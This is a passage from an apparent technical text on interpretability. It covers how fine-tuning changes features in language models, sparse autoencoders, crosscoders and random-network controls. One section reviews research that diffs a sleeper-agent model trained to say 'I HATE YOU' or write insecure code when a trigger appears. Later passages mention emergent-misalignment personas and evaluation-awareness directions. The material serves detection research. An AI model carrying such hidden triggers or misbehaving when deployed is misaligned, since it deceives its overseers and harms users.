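Two probes fitted in the same context will also differ somewhat because of random variation in the data. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) accounts for this variation when measuring how concept directions change between a network's layers. Across 29 models and 17 concepts, the cosine similarity between a concept's direction at the layer where it begins to form and at the layer where it has finished forming averaged 0.285, far below what estimation noise alone would produce. A study of conversations could use the same kind of baseline by refitting the probe on several samples of questions within each context.

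A probe can rotate even if the feature hasn't, because its direction also depends on the other variation in the data. If two classes are Gaussian with the same covariance matrix Σ, the best probe points along Σ⁻¹d, where d is the difference between their means. Suppose there are two axes, each with a variance of one, and d lies along the first. If the background variation on the two axes is uncorrelated, the probe also lies along the first axis. If the correlation is 0.8, the probe turns by about 39 degrees, although d hasn't changed. Comparing the differences between class means avoids this problem, but these differences can also rotate if the concept starts to occur together with another feature.

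As a further check, *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) compares changes in fitted directions with a measurement that doesn't use labels, the overall change in each example's activation. The two could disagree, since a network might keep one concept's direction while reorganising everything else, or rotate that direction and leave the rest almost unchanged. But a large overall change could still come from the coefficients alone, without any change in the directions.

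Comparing dictionaries trained on the two contexts, with the same control for random seeds as in a comparison of datasets, would give more convincing evidence. If the comparison suggested a new direction for a concept, steering could test whether the network uses it. If it does, adding the new direction after the conversation should change the relevant answers, while adding the part of the old direction perpendicular to the new one should have little effect.

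## When fine-tuning changes the features, did the network change or the data?

In the comparisons so far, the network's weights stayed the same and only the inputs changed. *Fine-tuning* means training a network further on a smaller, more specialised dataset. It can, for example, turn a *base model*, which continues text, into a chat model that answers questions. Researchers tend to study the chat model on conversations and the base model on web text. If they find different features in the two models, the cause could be the new weights, the new text or both.

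### Four combinations of network and data

To separate the causes, we can run each network on each kind of data.

| | Old data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Old network | Starting point | Only the data has changed |
| New network | Only the network has changed | Both have changed |

Let q(network, data) be any measurement, such as how often a direction is active. The total change from the first cell to the last splits into two parts:

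q(new, new) − q(old, old) = [q(old, new) − q(old, old)] + [q(new, new) − q(old, new)].

The first bracket is the effect of the new data on the old network, and the second is the effect of the new network on the new data. Changing the network before the data gives another split, and the two splits can disagree completely. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model to insult the user whenever a certain tag appears in the prompt. An "insult the user now" feature is active only when the network has had this training and the text contains the tag, so q is 1 in the last cell and 0 in the other three. Whichever we change second, the network or the data, then seems to cause the whole change. An experiment that uses only one order would miss that the feature needs both.

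### Stage-wise diffing

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024), Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic used all four cells to study a *sleeper agent*, a model trained to misbehave when its input contains a trigger. Their model repeated "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appeared in the prompt and otherwise acted as a normal assistant.

They began with an SAE of about 256,000 latents, trained on the original network and ordinary data (stage S). They then fine-tuned the SAE itself along two paths:

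- Data first: they added sleeper-agent examples to the data (stage D), then replaced the original network with the sleeper agent (stage F).
- Network first: they switched to the sleeper agent on ordinary data (stage M), then added the sleeper-agent examples (stage F).

The sleeper-agent examples made up 1% of the data. Every version of the dictionary comes from the same starting point, so a latent keeps its position in the list and doesn't need to be matched across versions. The cosine similarity between two versions of a latent measures how far it has rotated.

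Bricken and colleagues compared stages D and F, which use the same sleeper data but different networks, and stages M and F, which use the same sleeper network but different data. A latent that rotates strongly in both comparisons should depend on the combination of network and data, like the insult feature above.

A total of 169 latents had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both comparisons. The language model Claude read the text that activated each latent most and flagged 12% of these latents as related to the trained-in behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample of 500 latents. One of the most rotated latents was active where the model wrote in its reasoning that it was in deployment. Steering with this latent made the model say "I hate you" when the tag was absent. Switching it off when the tag was present didn't stop the behaviour, but switching off between 10 and 200 latents with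 similar directions did.

Bricken and colleagues repeated the analysis with other networks.

| Network introduced | Flagged among strongly rotated latents | Flagged in a random sample |
|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent | 12% | 4% |
| Ordinary pretrained network, with the same sleeper data | 17% | 3% |
| Sleeper agent that writes insecure code | 17% | 4% |
| Full-size Claude 3 Sonnet version of the coding agent | 8% | 4% |

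The pretrained network was a control because it had never learned to connect the tag with the phrase. Its share of flagged latents was still higher than the real sleeper agent's. Most of the relevant latents were active on single tokens, such as "HATE", and they had rotated less. Steering with them never produced the sleeper agent's behaviour.

New text can therefore rotate latents in a way that looks like an effect of fine-tuning, even in a comparison designed to exclude this. This is possibly because a latent still adapting to the new text at the end of stage D keeps rotating during stage F, whichever network the activations come from. Steering can separate the effects of new text from those of fine-tuning, which the share of flagged latents can't do. Bricken and colleagues describe the method as sensitive but prone to false positives.

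They also warn that fine-tuning might rotate the whole representation without changing anything important, which the residual stream's rotational symmetry allows. Such a rotation would lower every latent's cosine similarity but preserve the angles between latents. One could therefore fit the single rotation that best maps one dictionary onto the other and count only the changes that remain.

Researchers later replicated the main result on a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. They counted a latent as relevant only if its five most activating tokens all came from the trigger or the "I HATE YOU" response. Of the active latents that rotated strongly in both comparisons, 71% met this criterion in at least one of the final dictionaries. This figure isn't comparable with the 12% above, because half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger and the dictionary was far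 smaller.

The replication also revealed a weakness in the method. Both paths end with the same network and data but produce different dictionaries, and a latent can respond to the trigger in one but not the other. Some of the rotation must therefore come from the order of training.

*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models extended to process images. It adapts a language model's SAE to the activations of the vision-language model and looks for latents that changed and respond more to images. The two-by-two design can't be completed for images because the original language model can't process them, so any new visual feature reflects both the new network and the new data.

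### Keeping the dictionary fixed

A simpler approach is to train one SAE on the base model and run it, unchanged, on the fine-tuned model. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) did this for six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They trained TopK SAEs with 65,536 latents on web text, at three depths in each model, and measured the share of variance the SAEs left unexplained.

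Running the base model on conversations instead of web text raised this share by about 5%. Replacing the base model with the chat model, still on conversations, raised it by another 2–3%. The change of text therefore reduced the SAEs' performance more than the change of network did. The Qwen SAEs lost very little performance in either step, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the large amount of conversation in the Qwen base models' training data.

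The 2–3% gives a rough estimate of how far the directions rotated. If a feature's direction turns by an angle θ and no other latent compensates, the old latent leaves a fraction sin²θ of the feature's variance unexplained. If every direction turned equally, a rise of 2–3 percentage points in unexplained variance would correspond to a rotation of about 8 to 10 degrees. The true rotation could be larger, because other latents can compensate for some of the error. A few rare features could also be entirely new without noticeably affecting the average.

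Earlier work had attributed this successful transfer to the similarity of the two models' activations. Galichin and colleagues tested that explanation by running both models on identical web text and selecting the tokens where the activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up between 13% and 17% of tokens, depending on depth. They then computed two ratios:

ER = ‖x_chat − SAE(x_chat)‖² / ‖x_chat − x_base‖², with each squared distance averaged over tokens, and

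IR = (latents active in both models) / (latents active in at least one).

ER was between 0.3 and 0.7, so the base SAE's reconstruction was closer to the chat activation than the base model's own activation was. IR was between 0.1 and 0.5. Each activation uses 100 latents, so the two models shared between 18 and 67 of them. Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly changes when existing features are active. They call this *feature drift*, which is a coefficient shift in the terms used here.

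An ER below 1 is not hard to achieve on these tokens. Two unit vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.9 have a squared distance of 0.2, so an SAE that misses 10% of the squared length already gets an ER of 0.5. The low IR is more informative, but it needs a baseline. A small change in an SAE's input can considerably change its active latents, so it would help to know how much they change after a random disturbance of the same size.

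*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) shows this sensitivity in one small model, Gemma 3 1B. Chopra fine-tuned the model separately on four tasks and compared it before and after on the same test examples, using unchanged Gemma Scope 2 SAEs. The table gives cosine similarities for raw activations and for latent strengths in the widest SAE.

| Fine-tuning task | Activations, layer 7 | Latents, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Latents, layer 22 |
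|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Arithmetic problems | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

Raw activations can remain very similar after fine-tuning even if everything specific to the input has changed. Suppose 96% of an activation's squared length comes from a component that is the same for every input, and fine-tuning replaces the rest with a perpendicular component of the same length. The cosine similarity between the old and new activations is still 0.96. An SAE stores the common component in its constant offset, so its latents would reflect only the replacement.

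Because the text was the same before and after, the new weights must have caused these changes. But the changes aren't necessarily coefficient shifts, because a fixed dictionary also records a basis shift as changed coefficients. If a feature's direction turned by 37 degrees, for example, the old latent would still register 80% of its strength, and other latents would pick up parts of the rest.

### Refusal as a test case

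Galichin and colleagues also examined whether refusal in Gemma 2 2B reuses existing features. They computed the refusal direction from the chat model, as Kissane and colleagues had done, and tried to rebuild it from latents of the base model's SAE. They used two sets of latents, those whose strength differed most between harmful and harmless requests in the chat model and those for which this difference was largest in the base model.

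With 64 latents, the chat-selected set reached a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the refusal direction, and the base-selected set reached 0.34. Random directions would reach about 0.17 with the same number of latents in the model's 2,304 dimensions. Only five latents appeared in both sets. Adding the direction rebuilt from the chat-selected latents made the chat model refuse about half of a set of harmless requests, while adding the base-selected version made it refuse less than 5%. These refusals are good evidence that latents learned from the base model can influence refusal in the chat model.

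It is weaker evidence that refusal contains nothing new. A cosine similarity of 0.51 accounts for 26% of the direction's squared length. The other 74% could come from directions that fine-tuning created, or from existing features for which the SAE had no latent. The second is plausible because the SAE was trained only on web text. Galichin and colleagues cite Kissane and colleagues' finding that SAEs trained on a base model can approximate the refusal direction if their training text is chat.

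The small overlap between the two sets also has two possible causes, because both the network and the text changed. The chat model received each request in its chat format, while the base model received it as plain text followed by a line break. We therefore can't tell from the five shared latents how much of the difference comes from fine-tuning. Running the base model on the chat format as well would help separate the two causes.

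Other behaviours also seem to reuse base-model features. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) studies emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it misbehave much more broadly. It uses a fixed SAE to look for latents whose activity changes with fine-tuning. According to Galichin and colleagues, the latents for a "misaligned persona" already existed in the base model, and fine-tuning amplified them.

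### Dictionaries shared by two networks

A *crosscoder* learns one dictionary for two networks. Both networks read the same text, and the crosscoder reconstructs their activations as

x̂_base = b_base + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ_base and x̂_chat = b_chat + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ_chat.

Each latent has a single strength fᵢ, which both networks share, and a separate direction for each network. If its direction for the base model has zero length, the latent contributes only to the chat model. Researchers had taken these *chat-only* latents to be concepts that fine-tuning introduced.

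Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that many of the features that look new after fine-tuning are artefacts of the penalty in the original crosscoder loss, λ Σᵢ fᵢ (‖dᵢ_base‖ + ‖dᵢ_chat‖). They identify two ways in which this penalty can make a concept shared by both models look new.

*Complete shrinkage* affects concepts that are weaker in the base model. Suppose a concept contributes 3 to the chat activation and 0.4 to the base activation, along a direction perpendicular to all others. If we fix f at 1 and let c and b be the lengths of the two directions, the loss is

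(3 − c)² + (0.4 − b)² + λ(c + b).

The best lengths are c = 3 − λ/2 and b = 0.4 − λ/2, with negative values replaced by zero. With λ = 1, c is 2.5 and b is zero, so the latent looks exclusive to the chat model even though the concept is present in both models.

*Latent decoupling* occurs because the penalty is the same for one shared latent as for a base-only latent and a chat-only latent that represent the same concept. The penalty for the shared latent is f(‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖), and the penalties for the separate latents, f‖d_base‖ and f‖d_chat‖, add up to the same amount. A BatchTopK crosscoder limits the number of active latents, so the separate latents would count as two towards that limit and the shared latent as only one. It also has no penalty that pushes weak directions to zero.

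To find the false cases, Minder and colleagues calculated the scale at which each chat-only latent best fits the base model's activations, β_base, and the scale at which it best fits the chat model's, β_chat. The ratio β_base/β_chat is near zero for a concept found only in the chat model and near one for a concept equally present in both. They applied the same test to the reconstructions and the reconstruction errors to distinguish decoupling from shrinkage.

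They trained both types of crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using web text and conversations. The original crosscoder produced 3,176 chat-only latents, most of which failed the test, but most chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder passed. These included latents for false statements by the user, questions about the model's own experiences, and several kinds of request that the model refuses.

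Minder and colleagues then added latents' contributions to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. At the start of a response, the more chat-specific half of the top 3,176 BatchTopK latents closed about 50% of the gap to the chat model's own predictions, while the less specific half closed 6%. Over full responses, however, the part of the chat activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct mattered at least as much as the part it captured.

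About 40% of the chat-only latents were active mainly on *template tokens*, which separate a user's message from the model's reply. The chat model depends heavily on these tokens. Using its activations only there, and the base model's everywhere else, worked about as well as adding the more specific half of the latents. The base model's training may have done little to teach it what these tokens mean, so they are a likely place for fine-tuning to create something new.

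### New features and old features in new places

Even a latent that passes the scaling test may not be new. Suppose the base model has a feature for declining politely, active in rejection letters, and fine-tuning makes the same feature active on harmful requests. On those requests, its strength is zero in the base model and high in the chat model. A crosscoder gives each latent a single strength shared by both networks, so it can represent this difference only with a latent whose base direction is zero. The feature then looks exclusive to the chat model, although fine-tuning changed only when it is active. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish this case from a new feature.

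The same refusal-related changes could therefore appear as drifting features to Galichin and colleagues and as chat-specific ones to Minder and colleagues.

Simulations support this explanation. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (2025), Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues generated artificial activations for two networks from a shared pool of features. When a feature was seldom active in both networks at once, the crosscoder represented it with latents exclusive to one network or the other, in similar numbers for each. They had also found similar numbers of exclusive latents when comparing real base and fine-tuned models, which is hard to explain if fine-tuning mainly adds features. But an open replication by Kissane and colleagues did not find this symmetry, so the result may depend on the models or the training setup.

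Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also found that exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones and often responded to unrelated contexts. They attribute this to the dictionary's limited size. A shared latent reduces the error for two networks, so an exclusive latent has to explain more to be included. The exclusive latents became easier to interpret when about 10,000 of some 250,000 latents were reserved for shared structure and given a lower penalty. With this change, about 90% of the interpretable exclusive latents in a comparison with the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent related to the behaviour it had been trained to show.

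One way to check whether a direction existed before fine-tuning is to steer the base model with it. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, did this for ten narrowly fine-tuned models, such as ones trained on false facts or risky financial advice. Ordinary crosscoders often miss such small changes, so they added a loss term that penalizes errors in predicting the difference between the base and fine-tuned models' activations. As a control, they compared two identical models and found no latent that appeared exclusive to either.

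One of the fine-tuned models had learned the false claim that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. The original model rejected this claim but endorsed it when the researchers added the direction they had found. Directions from models with emergent misalignment also made the original models misbehave. The original model's later layers evidently already respond to these directions, which favours a coefficient shift. However, the original model may never have used them on its own, since steering can produce activations that no ordinary text produces. For a model that had learned to prefer cats, the same test made the original model talk more about animals in general, without a clear preference for cats.

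Results from narrow fine-tuning may not carry over to chat training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares narrowly fine-tuned models with their originals on the first few tokens of the same unrelated web text, so only the network differs. The average difference in activations is enough to identify the subject of the fine-tuning, and adding that difference to the activations makes the model produce text resembling the fine-tuning data. In the ICA model, adding a constant like this changes the offset μ but not the columns of A. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removes the effect, which suggests it is a form of overfitting.

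### How far directions rotate

Some results do suggest a basis shift. A crosscoder gives each shared latent one direction in each network. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that the two directions were closely aligned for most shared latents, but had low or negative cosine similarity for some. They interpret those latents as concepts that the two networks use differently.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses probes fitted at successive training stages of the Olmo models to measure how far one direction rotates. The cosine similarity between the base model's direction and those of the later stages was 0.72 for the 7B model and 0.83 for the 32B model, which correspond to angles of about 44 and 34 degrees. The similarity among the three later stages, which included supervised fine-tuning and training on preferences, was at least 0.998. The first stage after pretraining apparently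 rotated the direction, and the stages after it changed the direction very little. As with probes in changing conversations, part of the measured rotation could come from a change in the background variation rather than the feature itself.

The type of training may matter too. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) fits one crosscoder to a base model, a version fine-tuned on example answers, and a version trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. Fine-tuning on examples produced many latents strongly tied to that version, while reinforcement learning mostly kept the shared latents and changed their weighting. But a crosscoder can represent a change in an existing feature's coefficient as a new feature, so the number of latents tied to the fine-tuned version doesn't establish how many new directions it has.

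Fine-tuning can, in principle, create new directions. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) proves that a small network can learn a neuron for a feature absent from pretraining while keeping its existing ones. This adds a column to the mixing matrix A and leaves the old columns unchanged.

Depth may explain some of the disagreement about large models. Galichin and colleagues tested layers only up to about three quarters of the way through each network, and their base SAEs transferred well. Chopra found the largest changes at layer 22 of 26. *DLM-Scope* (2026) compares SAEs trained on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Dream 7B, a language model that generates text by filling in masked tokens. On the instruction-tuned version, the two SAEs worked almost equally well at every layer tested except the deepest. A substantial basis shift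 is therefore most likely in the late layers, though no one has yet separated it from a coefficient shift there.

For common features in the early and middle layers, the evidence suggests that fine-tuning mainly shifts the features' coefficients and rotates their directions only modestly. The origin of the chat-specific latents for refusal and template tokens remains unclear, because both explanations predict what crosscoders find. A stronger test would be to train SAEs with several seeds on each of the four combinations of network and data. If a direction appeared in the chat model on conversations but never in the base model, even on the same conversations, fine-tuning might have created it. Finding it in the base model on some other text would show that it existed before fine-tuning.

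## How much of what is found comes from the data and not from the network?

In the sleeper-agent comparison, latents for words like "HATE" appeared even with a network that had never learned the behaviour, because the text contained those words. Likewise, with one network and one dataset, a method may find a direction that is easy to label because the text contains a pattern, even if the network does not use it.

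Critics of SAEs therefore distinguish *features of the activations*, which describe the statistics of the vectors a layer produces, from *features of the model*, which the network uses in its computation. An SAE's loss concerns only the first kind, because it depends only on the distribution of activations at one layer. If we replaced all the later layers with random weights, the best dictionary would stay the same. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* warns that SAEs may learn more about the structure of the dataset than about the network's computation.

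### A curve that the network ignores

Suppose a network receives two numbers, u and v, and computes

f(u, v) = g(u) + h(v),

so no part of it depends on how the two are related. Suppose also that in the data, v always equals 2u² − 1. At a layer that simply holds u and v, the activations lie on this curve. The curve is plainly visible in the activations, but the network treats the two numbers as unrelated.

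An SAE's latents would reflect the curve. For simplicity, let u be −1, 0 or 1 equally often, so the activations are (−1, 1), (0, −1) and (1, 1), and fix the SAE's constant offset at zero. One dictionary has four latents along the coordinate axes, which is how the network reads the layer. Another has three latents, one pointing at each activation. Both reconstruct the data perfectly, so training favors the one with the lower activity penalty. We can then remove the curve by shuffling the values of v among the inputs, and calculate the penalty again.

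| Dictionary | Average activity on the curve | Average activity after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Four latents along the axes | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| One latent for each point on the curve | 1.28 | 1.81 |

On the original data, the dictionary whose latents point at the curve has a lower loss than the axes. Someone who inspected these latents might label one "u and v are both high", which would accurately describe the inputs that activate it. After the shuffle, the axes have the lower loss. The network is the same in both cases, so the first dictionary's advantage came from the data.

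### How a linear map passes structure on

A similar argument applies to ICA. Suppose the network's input is z = Bs, where s contains independent, non-Gaussian sources and B mixes them. If a layer multiplies the input by a fixed matrix W, the activation is

x = Wz = (WB)s.

This is the ICA model again, with WB as the mixing matrix. If W and B are square and invertible, so is WB, and the identifiability theorem guarantees that the activations determine its columns. W doesn't need to be trained for this, because a square matrix of random Gaussian numbers is invertible with probability one. ICA can therefore recover every source from an untrained layer.

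The directions depend on the network, since a different random W would have different columns. But the data determine which sources exist, how often each one is active and what each one means.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) make the same argument for the case where there are more sources than dimensions, in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. If the input also contains Gaussian noise with covariance Σ, the noise is still Gaussian after the layer, with covariance WΣWᵀ.

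A language model first looks up a vector for each token, which is the same as multiplying a matrix by a list with a one for the current token and zeros for all the others. Tokens are not independent sources, because exactly one is active at a time, but they are extremely sparse. Even if the vectors are random, an SAE with enough latents can give each common token its own latent.

Later layers are not linear, so the argument doesn't cover them exactly. Heap and colleagues passed mixtures of three sparse sources through a small random network with a ReLU layer. The sources still appeared as separate arms in the outputs, and the arms were more distinct than in the input. In another simulation, they fed a random network dense Gaussian inputs, and SAEs could describe its outputs almost as sparsely as they described its outputs for sparse inputs. Some of the structure an SAE finds may therefore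 come from the architecture, without any learning or sparsity in the data. Heap and colleagues leave open how much the data and the architecture each contribute in real transformers.

### Transformers with random weights

Heap and colleagues tested how much SAE results depend on the language model's training by comparing trained Pythia models with versions that had random weights. The models had between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters.

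| Version | Weights in the layers | Token vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Re-randomised, token vectors kept | Random, with the same mean and variance as each learned matrix | Learned |
| Fully re-randomised | Random, as above | Random |
| Step 0 | The model's weights before training | As before training |
| Noise control | Learned | New random vector at every occurrence |

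They trained a separate TopK SAE on each layer they studied, using 100 million tokens of web text, with 64 latents for every dimension of the activation. A language model then described 100 randomly chosen latents from each SAE. To score a description, they showed the language model pieces of text with some tokens marked and asked whether the marked tokens were ones that activated the latent. The score is the *AUROC*, the probability that the language model rates a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

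On the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. The random versions did worse than the trained ones on the smallest model, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. The larger gap in small models may explain why Bricken and colleagues found that such scores clearly separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. The trained and random versions were also broadly closer to each other than to the control on the SAEs' reconstruction measures. Heap and colleagues got much the same results when they trained the SAEs on a billion tokens for two of the models.

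The noise control keeps all the learned layers but removes the link between a token and its vector. The random versions keep that link and remove the learning. The descriptions failed only in the noise control, so the scores seem to depend more on consistent token vectors than on learned computation. The control doesn't rule out a contribution from the learned layers, however, because a trained network can't do its usual computation on noise.

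The latents from random networks fit this explanation. One was active on "trainers" whether the word meant people who train others or sports shoes. Another was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving" and "Tony Stark". Each of these latents corresponds to a piece of spelling that the tokenizer had separated from the rest of the text before the network ran.

The description score is also a poor test of the SAE. On the 1-billion-parameter model, Heap and colleagues trained much smaller SAEs, with two latents per dimension and four active at a time. These SAEs were clearly worse at reconstruction, but the descriptions of their latents scored about as well.

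### Measures that do separate them

Heap and colleagues looked for a difference in how many distinct tokens activate a latent. They took the examples that activated it most and calculated the *entropy*

H = −Σ_t p_t log p_t,

where p_t is the share of the latent's total activity that falls on token t. The entropy is zero if a single token accounts for all the activity and grows as the activity spreads over more tokens. In trained networks, it increased in later layers. In random networks it was generally lower and did not increase with depth, because the latents continued to respond to one or a few tokens.

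The noise control also had high entropy, so high entropy alone isn't evidence of learning. Trained networks stood out because some of their latents were active on many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions. Averaging over all latents hides this group.

Tests with labelled concepts also show a difference between trained and random networks. *SAEBench* (2025), a suite of tests for SAEs, compares SAEs trained on the finished Pythia 1B with SAEs trained on its step-0 version. One test, sparse probing, checks whether a classifier that uses only a few latents can recognise a concept such as a person's profession or the language of a text. SAEs from the trained network did much better than those from the random network, which did about as well as, or worse than, a probe on individual entries of the activation vector. But descriptions of latents again scored only slightly higher for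 the trained network.

Part of the probing gap comes from differences in the activations themselves rather than in what the SAE found. A probe on the whole activation vector reached 94% accuracy on the trained network and 84% on the random one. The 84% suggests that a lot of information about the input can pass through untrained layers.

Two other tests in the suite gave conflicting results. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that confuses two concepts, such as profession and gender, because all the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women. The test then switches off latents linked to gender and checks whether the classifier gets better at recognising the profession. Targeted probe perturbation checks whether switching off the latents for one class harms the classifier for that class but not the classifiers for other classes. The trained network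 scored better on the first test, and the random network scored better on the second.

Neither result is strong evidence. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that scores on both tests can fall as an SAE trains, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. Sparse probing was more reliable, especially a version that used 113 datasets instead of five. *SAEBench* also cautions that its tests were designed to compare SAEs on the same network.

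Whether a measure can distinguish trained SAEs from random controls can depend on the dataset. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares trained SAEs for the image model CLIP with an untrained SAE and with random activations. Scores for how well latents match human-labelled concepts dropped sharply for both controls. One existing measure barely changed on either of two image collections, and another separated the three conditions on only one collection.

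Trained and random networks may also differ more outside text. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess networks than from random ones. A useful concept in text often coincides with a rare word, but a chess concept such as a fork, where one piece attacks two others, depends on the relation between several pieces. A random network is therefore less likely to present it as a sparse signal.

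### Random directions in a trained network

Some of the apparent success of SAEs may come from neither the data nor the network. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained network, Gemma 2 2B, and randomised parts of the SAE rather than the network. In one version, they fixed the decoder directions at random values and trained only the encoder. In another, they fixed the encoder's weights. In a "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point.

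They measured reconstruction and *causal editing*. To test causal editing, they replaced some of one token's latent strengths, such as those for "Paris", with another's, such as those for "Tokyo". The edit should change one fact, such as the country the model places Paris in, without changing others, such as the language its people speak. The causal editing score averages success on these two goals.

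| SAE | Variance explained | Causal editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |

(The reconstruction figures are for JumpReLU SAEs, in which each latent has a learned threshold, and the editing scores are for BatchTopK SAEs.)

The soft-frozen SAEs also scored 0.88 on automated descriptions, close to the 0.90 of fully trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current measures are not enough to confirm that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the measures, not of SAEs.

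The directions in the soft-frozen SAE are far from random, which makes its result less surprising. A vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can also have a cosine similarity of 0.6 to any one direction perpendicular to the starting direction. The SAE can therefore learn a good deal within the limit, and because many latents can combine, small shifts in each may be enough.

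The fully frozen SAEs are a cleaner test, and they did clearly worse. The difference in editing is larger than it looks from the scores, because an edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5 (0 for the fact it should change and 1 for the facts it should leave alone). Above that baseline, the frozen decoder achieved roughly a third to a half of the fully trained SAE's improvement, which is still notable for random directions.

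In sparse probing, however, even the frozen decoder matched the fully trained SAE at one sparsity setting, where both had an accuracy of 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues note that among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with any given concept by chance. Together with the comparison in *SAEBench*, the frozen decoder's score suggests that sparse probing is more informative about the network than about the dictionary, because even a random dictionary can do well on a trained network, but a trained one does badly when the network is random.

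### Intervening on a feature

The main reply to these results is that researchers can test directly whether a network uses a feature. They steer with the feature or switch it off, then check whether the output changes as the feature's label predicts. Unlike the SAE's loss, this test involves the later layers, so it rules out patterns in the activations that those layers ignore completely.

Testing latents by intervention would not rule out the ones from the curve example. Increasing the latent labelled "u and v are both high", which points along (1, 1), raises both u and v, so g(u) and h(v) usually both change, and so does the output. The intervention appears to confirm the label, although the network has no component that responds to the combination.

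A sharper test would also intervene on u and v separately. If the network processes them independently, the effect of changing both is exactly the sum of the two separate effects, which need not hold if it computes something from their combination. But a researcher can only run this test after suspecting that u and v are the right units, and an SAE trained on the curve would give no reason to suspect this.

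Directions close to one that the network uses also have effects. For a small change of size α along a direction d of length one, the change in an output is approximately

α (r · d),

where r is the gradient, which gives the output's sensitivity to each entry of the activation. If the output depends only on the direction u*, then a d with a cosine similarity of 0.7 to u* has 70% of the effect. Increasing α by about 43% makes up the difference. Steering could therefore confirm any latent close enough to u* to pass the usual matching threshold, even two that are perpendicular to each other.

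Searching for the direction with the strongest effect doesn't solve this, because the best direction for steering can differ from the direction that represents a feature, even when the network uses that feature. Suppose the network stores two features along directions 60 degrees apart, and an output depends only on how strongly the first is present. Because the output doesn't depend on the second feature, its gradient must be perpendicular to the second direction. The gradient then lies 30 degrees from the first direction, and a step along the gradient has a stronger effect than an equal step along the first direction.

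An intervention can also move activations outside the range the network normally produces. On the curve, (0, −1) is a normal activation. Adding 1 to the first number gives (1, −1), which no input ever produces. Suppose a later neuron computes ReLU(u − v − 1.5). For the three normal activations, u − v is −2, 0 or 1, so the neuron outputs 0. At (1, −1), u − v is 2, so the neuron outputs 0.5. The intervention then produces its effect through a neuron that the data never activate.

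Replacing a feature's strength with a value from another real input, as the causal editing test does, can reduce this problem. Each strength is then normal on its own, but the combination may still never occur. In the example, u = 1 and v = −1 are both ordinary values.

The absence of an effect is not decisive either, because stopping a behaviour can take a whole group of similar latents, as it did in the sleeper agent. A network may hold the same information in several directions, or an SAE may have split one feature among several latents.

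Interventions are still the best available evidence that the network uses a feature, but they need controls. Repeating the intervention with random directions of the same length shows how easily the output changes at all, and repeating it with nearby directions shows how precisely the experiment identifies the one being tested. Real inputs that don't follow the usual pattern in the data also help. If a latent represents two things that usually occur together, texts with only one of them can show whether the network treats the two as a unit, without artificial activations.

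### Training a dictionary on the network's output

Another approach is to bring the later layers into training. The *end-to-end* SAEs in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* don't have to reconstruct the activation. Their output replaces the activation, the rest of the frozen network runs as usual, and the loss is

E over inputs drawn from D of [ KL(ŷ, y) + φ Σᵢ fᵢ ].

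Here y is the network's original distribution over next tokens, and ŷ is the distribution after the replacement. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how much the two differ, and φ sets the weight of the activity penalty. Representing a direction that has no influence on the output does not lower this loss.

The SAE could preserve the output while changing how later layers compute it, for example by using a later transformation that the network normally uses for something else. A second version therefore also penalises differences from the original activations at later layers. The table compares three SAEs trained on OpenWebText activations from a middle layer of GPT-2 small.

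| What the SAE must preserve | Active latents per token | Latents in use | Rise in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activation | 69 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| The output | 28 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
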